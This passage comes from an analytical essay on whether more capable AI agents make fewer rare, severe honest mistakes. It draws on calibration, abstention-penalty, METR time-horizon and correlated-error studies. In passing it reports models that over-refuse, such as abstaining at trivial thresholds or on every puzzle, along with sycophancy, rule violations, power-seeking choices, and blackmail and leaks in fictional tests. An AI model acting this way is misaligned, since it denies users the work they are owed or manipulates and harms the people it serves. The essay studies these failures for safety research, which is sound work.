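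Benchmarks are even worse at measuring severe errors than these numbers indicate, because most of their questions give a model no opportunity to do serious harm. A wrong birthday on SimpleQA harms no one, and 4,326 such questions can't show whether a model would delete a database if it had the chance. Harm is hard to weigh even in tests that allow it. When Rabanser and colleagues scored the harm from agents' rule violations, they counted the most severe kind only four times as much as the mildest.

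Safety engineers in other industries work to much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Rabanser and colleagues also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems, as requiring a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. For equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shut-off, engineers usually describe that level as a band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Showing a probability below even 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a dangerous failure.

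The aviation and nuclear industries don't rely on counting accidents. The aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, always giving the same result for the same inputs, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. A language model is harder to analyse in this way because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote down.

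### What high stakes demand of confidence

Solving the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty rule for the threshold shows how confident an agent must be when a wrong action costs *L* times what a right one gains. It should act only if its confidence *p* satisfies

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The agent needs to be about 91% confident when *L* is 10, 99% when *L* is 100, and 99.9% when *L* is 1,000.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions at a stated confidence of 99.9%, and each error loses about as much as 1,000 correct actions gain. If 99.9% of the actions are correct, the agent makes about two errors and roughly breaks even. If 99.5% are correct, it makes about ten errors, and its net loss is about 8,000 times the gain from one correct action. This overconfidence adds only 0.004 to the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) if these are its only actions, and 0.0008 if they are a fifth of its actions. Grok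 3's ECE in Tao and colleagues' comparison was 0.08, a hundred times the latter figure. The usual method of calculating ECE also puts all answers between 90% and 100% confidence into one group, so overconfidence at 99.9% can cancel out underconfidence at 92%.

A tester could instead count errors only among the answers given at 99.9%. If the tester fails any agent that makes six or more errors in 2,000 such answers, the well-calibrated agent would wrongly fail about 2% of the time and the overconfident one would wrongly pass about 7% of the time. But this test requires 2,000 answers at that level of confidence and an answer key with no more mistakes than the agent makes.

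### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures their performance at two levels of reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 80%.

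In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80% success, about 14 times shorter. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimates were 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%, a ratio of between six and seven. The size of the newer gap is uncertain. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models completed more of its tasks.

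The newest results are even harder to interpret. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31. By August METR had not published horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also change the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, but the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out the current 99% horizon. If the success rate follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of task length, extending the February estimates for Opus 4.6 to 99%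 gives a horizon of about nine seconds. This is not a credible measurement, because so little of the data lies near that end of the curve. But it shows that a model with a 14-hour horizon at 50% could have a very short one at 99%.

The horizons also average over very different tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Each task was run only six times, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. Failures are usually harmless, but the horizons count an agent that gives up on a bug the same as one that deletes the code.

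### All of *k* attempts, and the worst of *k*

Some testers count a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all *k* attempts, a measure written pass^*k*. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both average 90%. With eight attempts per task, the first agent scores 43% (0.9⁸) and the second still scores 90%. The measure helps identify agents that can't reliably repeat a success, but agent D from the previous section gets the same score whether it makes a mistake on a task once or on every attempt.

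HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, also has a worst-of-*k* score, which is the lowest score among *k* responses to the same conversation. Suppose a model's responses score 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise. Its average is 0.82, but its expected worst score over 16 responses is about 0.25. A patient receives only one response, so the average better describes a typical patient's experience, while the worst score is closer to what a hospital with thousands of patients should worry about.

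Both measures still depend on how many responses a tester can collect. If one response in 1,000 is dangerous, a set of 16 has less than a 2% chance of including one, and a tester needs about 700 responses to the same question for a better than even chance of finding one. Neither measure can reveal a failure that happens only in situations the test doesn't include.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

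Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, the request has a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability. Estimating this probability for each request gives more information than recording whether one response was harmful, because it shows how close the request came to causing a failure.

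The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises as the set grows, since a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective request. If *p* is the highest probability among *n* requests, extreme value theory suggests that −ln(−ln *p*) should rise in a straight line with ln *n*. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and extended it to larger sets. For example, suppose the top request in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the top request in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives about 1 in 460 for the top request in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the top request in 100,000.

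The tests mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, the share was 72%. Some of the other forecasts were far off, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. About a third of the method's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% of forecasts from a simpler statistical method.

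The method also worked on a less adversarial problem. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

These results make rare failures easier to anticipate, but only under certain conditions. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives. The sample and the later requests came from the same source, so the results don't cover changes in what users ask. The researchers also had to choose the harmful behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it.

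None of the forecast behaviours was an honest mistake, and the method might suit some mistakes better than others because it relies on near misses. An agent that sometimes leans towards deleting a doubtful folder would show a small probability of deletion that grows as testers try more folders. But an agent that always deletes an irreplaceable folder when the server has an unusual arrangement of links, and never otherwise, might show nothing in a small sample, and a forecast based on that sample would be badly wrong.

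### Whether models become more cautious as the stakes rise

Even if tests can't rule out rare errors, an agent might still avoid the worst of them by being more careful when more is at stake. Several teams have tested this by telling models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and letting them decline to answer.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions. In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When offered the same odds as a bet with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could weigh the risk on its own, but often failed to do so while also solving a problem.

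Scores improved when the work was split into separate prompts, first for an answer, then for a confidence figure and then for a decision. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.5 to −1.3 per question, still below the zero that a model would get by refusing every question. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement.

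Newer models mostly did no better. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, abstained at nearly the same rate across penalties from 0.1 to 100. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

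Wang and colleagues also used software outside the model to apply the *L*/(1 + *L*) threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that models' stated confidence often reflects their uncertainty, but that the models don't use it when choosing whether to answer. On these questions, though, the models' ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so their confidence was also badly wrong, and applying the threshold could not make up for that.

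The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA are a partial exception, since they abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, though not enough. The prompt may explain some of the difference, because it gave the threshold as a percentage, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues gave the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. SimpleQA's short factual questions may also make it easier for a model to notice that it doesn't know the answer.

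Models can abstain more often for reasons that have little to do with the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point. The models answered few questions at the 90% threshold, and 81% of those answers were right. A developer who saw only the jump to 91% could easily conclude that the models were weighing the risk.

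Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Most still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did compare the two numbers. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

Other models adjust to a stated confidence threshold, but by the wrong amount. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained more when it was less confident and when the threshold was higher. It gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it gave the threshold, so if the threshold rose by 10 points, its confidence had to rise by about 15 for it to be as likely to answer. In a similar test by Kumaran and colleagues,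 which Moon reviews, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. An agent that cautious would be tiresome to use, and people might tell it to stop asking.

Training changes behaviour more than stating the stakes does. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties for wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. When the model trained with a penalty of 10 did answer, it was right 95.8% of the time, above the 91% needed to justify answering at that penalty. But if a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, answering requires 99.9% accuracy. In a separate experiment, a smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every one. Larger penalties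 alone may therefore not produce an agent fit for decisions with such high stakes.

Trained caution can also disappear when the prompt changes slightly. Moon trained OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, to abstain according to a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions, but when Moon added an instruction to keep replies to a few words, it answered more than 93%. A tester who used only the original prompt would have found the model extremely cautious and missed how it behaves when a user asks for short replies.

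Applying the threshold in outside software avoids this weakness but still depends on good confidence figures. Moon corrected the models' confidence using questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and then applied the same correction to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 75%, the system scored worse than one that abstained on every question.

In all these experiments, the prompt specified how serious a mistake would be, and the model could only answer or decline. The results don't show whether an agent that hasn't been told how serious a mistake would be would open a folder, check the backup log or ask the owner before deleting something valuable.

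## Does competence alone reduce high-stakes mistakes? The argument step by step

Someone who expects competence to prevent honest mistakes can reasonably reply that more capable agents, which can gather information before they act, will do better than models that could only answer or decline.

### The claim at its strongest

A more capable agent knows more, for example that a backup job can stop partway and leave a folder that looks complete. It seems to recognise danger better, since the most capable recent models broke the airline's rules least often on τ-bench. It can also put more effort into difficult decisions. On GAIA's hardest tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini models and many Claude models took more actions, which they call a "try harder" strategy. Some failures get worse as models grow but disappear at still larger sizes, as with the bets in Hindsight Neglect. Shah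 and colleagues argue that standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly due to their high threshold for "severe".

The claim also affects research priorities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep overtaking the alternatives. They argue that if a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, it will probably improve without dedicated safety research, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. They don't conclude that AI is becoming safer overall, because more capable models also know more that could help someone build a weapon.

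The claim rests on five premises, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Error per task falls with competence | In a family of models with the same post-training, larger models err as often as smaller ones |
| 2. The fall extends to unusual, severe cases | Total error keeps falling while severe errors per decision stay level |
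| 3. Agents come to know when they may be wrong, and act on it | Newer agents' confidence separates right from wrong no better, or agents go ahead despite low confidence |
| 4. Error falls faster than exposure grows | The yearly number of harmful errors rises although the error rate falls |
| 5. Feedback corrects what remains | The same severe error recurs in later releases after the first reports of it |

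All five premises are empirical. Premise 4 also depends on whom we compare the agent with and how much weight we give one severe error against many small ones, and measurement cannot settle either judgement.

Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. An agent that errs as often as ever on unusual servers does little harm if it notices that they are unusual and asks. But a claim about total harm still needs premise 4, because errors can increase even as the error rate falls.

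### Premise 1: error per task falls with competence

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.

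Next, they compared how the capability score ranked the models with how each safety test ranked them. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low. They also estimated how much computation went into training each model and repeated the comparison with those estimates.

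| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | 83% |
| Coping with typos and rewording (AdvGLUE) | 66% | 69% |
| Recognising everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82% | 82% |
| Resisting the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −67% | −67% |

Around half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability. Misconceptions and trouble with rewording both cause honest mistakes, so these results support the premise. But sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer the user favours, got worse as models became more capable. If a user said the older folder was surely a duplicate, a more capable model of that period would have been more likely to agree.

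The main objection is that each generation also gets training aimed at these errors, so greater competence may not be what reduces them. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and rule-following improved noticeably in recent agents, while consistency and discrimination improved little. They suspect that developers deliberately trained for the first two, but can't confirm it because the leading companies keep their training methods private. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. On AA-Omniscience, Google's and Anthropic's newer models both gained knowledge, but their abstention changed in opposite directions.

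In Ren and colleagues' data, the correlation between capability and TruthfulQA was 70% even among pretrained models, which have had no training aimed at misconceptions. The amount of training computation also predicted the models' ranking on TruthfulQA about as well as the capability score did. So some errors do fall with competence alone, mainly those that come from not knowing something. But the models ranged from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and a high correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence about how one leading model will differ from the next.

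*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of agents, measured knowledge by scores on MMLU and GPQA. Among 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. But they were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers enlarged the group to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, and they could not establish why.

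Within a single developer's models, knowledge and safety were almost unrelated on average, while models from different developers often differed in safety despite having similar knowledge. Differences in targeted training would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between companies, and Wang and colleagues make no causal claim. They ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory. Blackmail is also deliberate, so these results are only indirect evidence about honest mistakes.

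A company that buys an agent may not care why it errs less, but the reason matters for whether safety researchers can leave mistakes alone. Gains from targeted training last only as long as someone keeps doing the training. Developers have commercial reasons to keep training against errors that customers notice and complain about, but a customer may never notice a deleted backup.

### Premise 2: the fall extends to unusual, severe cases

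Total errors can fall while severe errors stay as common as before. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its decisions and one error in 20 is severe, so 0.05% of its decisions are severe errors. If its successor errs on only 0.1% of decisions but still makes severe errors on 0.05%, half of its errors are severe.

Few tests can measure severe errors directly because they are rare, but in medical advice they are common enough to count. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which one doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists and other experienced doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A system could make a severe error by recommending a dangerous action or by leaving out a vital one.

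Across 20 language models and four medical tools that look up sources before answering, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. This partly supports the premise, since the best systems made far fewer severe errors than the worst. But the medical tools did better than the general models, so access to good sources also mattered. The researchers note that language models already score near the maximum on traditional tests of medical knowledge, and conclude that this has not made their advice reliably safe.

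More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and it could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Giving no advice was worse in this benchmark than the advice of any system tested, whereas a trivia test can treat "I don't know" as harmless. Similarly, an agent responsible for a server can do harm by failing to notice that the backup job has stopped.

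Unusual cases are harder still. When doctors changed details of a case in ways that did not affect the right advice, every model performed worse. A real server also differs in many irrelevant ways from the examples a model learned from.

The best reply is that general ability sometimes transfers suddenly to cases where models used to fail. Shah and colleagues point to GPT-4's sudden improvement on Hindsight Neglect, which came with an estimated tenfold increase in training computation, but they found only a few jumps of that size. If nobody can predict how large a model must be for such a recovery, the recovery doesn't help people who rely on earlier models.

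Testers also tend to overlook this kind of failure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that tests of agents' memory overwhelmingly involve an attacker who plants false information. It calls for tests of ordinary failures, such as when software shortens a long conversation to save space and drops a safety instruction. For instance, a user might tell an agent on Monday never to touch a certain folder, and by Thursday that instruction might be missing from the text the agent works from. The paper also recommends that every benchmark weight harm by severity and report how closely its scores track general capability. The evidence for premise 2 will stay thin until testers widely follow these recommendations.

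### Premise 3: agents come to know when they may be wrong, and act on it

More capable models are better at recognising danger in other agents' work. Wang and colleagues used R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of agents' actions that models must label safe or unsafe. Models with higher MMLU scores were better at telling the two apart, with a correlation of 0.71. The gain came mostly from catching more of the unsafe records, since the share of harmless records that models labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. R-Judge's headline score would hide this difference, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

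Ren and colleagues tested whether more capable models have more accurate confidence, using the probabilities that models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but that score also rewards accuracy itself. When they measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 20%. Calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in pretrained ones. Image classifiers showed the same difference between the two measures, so it isn't specific to language models. At least in the models of 2024, then, greater accuracy did not automatically bring more accurate confidence.

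Agents also have to act on their doubts, and most models hardly abstained more when researchers told them that errors carried a high penalty. The "try harder" strategy doesn't solve this problem. Models that used it took more actions on difficult tasks, but deleting a folder is easy even when the consequences are serious. An agent that saves its effort for difficult problems would put very little into that decision.

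The defender replies that training with penalties, or outside software that applies a threshold, can make an agent act on its uncertainty. Both have worked in part, but each is a deliberate measure against mistakes, so if premise 3 depends on them, competence alone isn't enough.

A model's failure to signal doubt can also become more dangerous as the model becomes more accurate. Wu and colleagues point to automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system without checking it. A doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

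### Premise 4: error falls faster than exposure grows

The expected harm from an agent is the number of unreviewed decisions multiplied by the error rate and the average loss per error. The table describes an invented company that switches from a fairly good agent to a much better one. It assumes that reviewers catch every error in the decisions they check.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
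| Decisions per year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that a person reviews | 90% | 0% |
| Unreviewed decisions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors that take effect | 100 | 1,000 |
| Severe errors, if they stay at 5% of all errors | 5 | 50 |
| Severe errors, if they stay at 0.05% of all decisions | 5 | 500 |

The new agent's error rate is a tenth of the old one's, but it causes ten times as many errors because the company gives it ten times as much work and no longer checks any of it, which increases unreviewed decisions a hundredfold. To keep the number of errors at 100, the error rate would have to fall to 0.01%. If each severe error costs $50,000, the yearly loss from severe errors rises from $250,000 to $2.5 million, or to $25 million if the rate of severe errors doesn't fall at all.

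The assumption about reviewers favours the old agent. If they missed a fifth of the errors in the work they checked, another 180 errors would get through, bringing the old total to 280. The new total would still be more than three times as high.

Competence drives much of this growth, because companies hand over more decisions, and higher-stakes ones, to agents that seldom fail. Hägele and colleagues expect more powerful models to take on longer and more complex tasks. But exposure need not grow faster than accuracy improves. A company could give the new agent the same workload and keep the same reviews, and it would then have only ten errors a year. Testing the premise would require counting unreviewed decisions, and measuring the harm they caused, over several years.

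### The people an agent replaces

A defender can say that the agent should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decisions. Suppose that staff used to make 200,000 of the company's million decisions and got 0.5% of them wrong, which is 1,000 errors a year. The new agent makes 200 errors on those same decisions and another 800 on decisions that nobody used to make. The total is the same as before, but the company makes five times as many decisions. On these numbers the company is better off, though the people harmed by the 800 extra errors may not be.

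Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on this comparison. They recruited 101 American generalist doctors to write treatment plans for their benchmark cases. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Doctors did better with AI than without it, but those who used it still scored below the leading models working alone. They averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the model and often left out valuable recommendations it had made. If they had included these, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model.

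This result supports replacing people more strongly than most results do, but it has limits. The doctors answered real questions that generalists had sent to specialists, so the cases were hard for them by design. The score also depends heavily on omissions, and a doctor writing a plan for a study may leave out steps they would take with a real patient.

### Copies that err together

Replacing many people with one model changes how errors are distributed, as well as how many there are. Suppose 1,000 companies have the same unusual server layout. If each relies on its own technician, who has a 1% chance of misreading it, about ten companies will lose data, and almost never more than 25. If they all rely on one model that has a 0.1% chance of misreading the layout and always reads it the same way, either none loses data or all 1,000 do. The expected number of losses falls from ten to one. But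 the model is the worse choice if losing data costs each company more than ten times as much when all the others lose theirs too, perhaps because no recovery service can handle them all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared decision rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than independent judges who are individually less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Real copies of a model may fail together less often, since Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more between attempts as reasoning gets longer. A thousand copies working on a long task would probably not all fail in the same way.

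Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend holds, greater competence will make errors rarer but more likely to occur in many models at once.

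Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that claims of excess agreement depend on how much agreement one expected. Models may agree just because they find the same questions difficult. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but a tempting wrong option could still attract otherwise unrelated models, and it might attract people too. Testing premise 4 requires a comparison with the correlation between human errors, which their study did not measure. They do cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

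Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by having up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom careful people would also have rejected. But if the models misjudge someone's CV in the same way, applying elsewhere won't help.

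### Premise 5: feedback corrects what remains

Feedback works very well on errors that are frequent and visible. If a coding agent writes a program that doesn't run, someone finds out within minutes, and the developer soon has thousands of examples to train on. The corrected model then replaces every copy at once, whereas a thousand technicians would each have to learn the lesson. Shah and colleagues expect general ability to rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, which would let developers find flawed assumptions one step at a time. They add that users are likely to discover abilities that a company has overlooked in its own model. Users would presumably discover many of its weaknesses too.

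Developers can learn much less from rare, irreversible errors. Suppose agents running on one developer's model delete 10 million folders a year, and one deletion in 100,000 destroys something irreplaceable. That makes 100 such errors a year. But owners discover the loss only when they need the folder, and if 2% of them do so within a year, the developer can learn of at most two cases in that time. By then it may have replaced the model. A single company whose agent deletes 10,000 folders a year would wait ten years on average for its first such error, and much longer to find out about it. Omissions are even harder to trace, because a patient who never had a test seldom learns that it would have helped.

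Automatic checking doesn't remove the difficulty. Kim and colleagues used models in place of an answer key to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A developer who used such a grader to look for rare errors would tend to miss the ones it shares with the model being graded.

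Shah and colleagues write that "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding how to reduce severe risks. They can still consistently set mistakes aside, because precautions such as staged deployment can be taken before any accident happens. But for the rarest errors, their position relies more on those precautions than on competence or feedback.

The best reply to the objection is that industries can deliberately collect rare errors. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting incidents, analysing each one, and requiring minimum reliability scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use. Two reports a year may be enough if the developer investigates them thoroughly and also counts near misses. Such a system could provide feedback on high-stakes mistakes, but someone has to set it up, and developers compete on benchmarks where doing so earns no credit.

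### Whether enough capability makes reliability automatic

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability is worth measuring separately from capability, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. They are answering the objection that separate measurement is pointless because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence. They accept that the objection is correct for a perfectly accurate model, just as a classifier that never errs cannot treat one group of people worse than another. But they call it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

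Their reply may concede both too little and too much. Some parts of reliability follow from accuracy well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its average score on their consistency measure is at least (2*a* − 1)², because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. An overconfident agent, whose stated confidence is never below its accuracy, has an expected calibration error of at most 1 − *a*.

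| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency score | Highest possible calibration error if overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.01 |

So an agent that succeeds 99% of the time must be fairly consistent, and it cannot be very overconfident on average. The objection is right to that extent, and it will become more so as models improve.

A high success rate does not guarantee good discrimination, meaning higher confidence in correct decisions than in mistaken ones, nor does it limit how severe the mistakes are. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time could be equally confident in every decision, and all of its errors could be severe.
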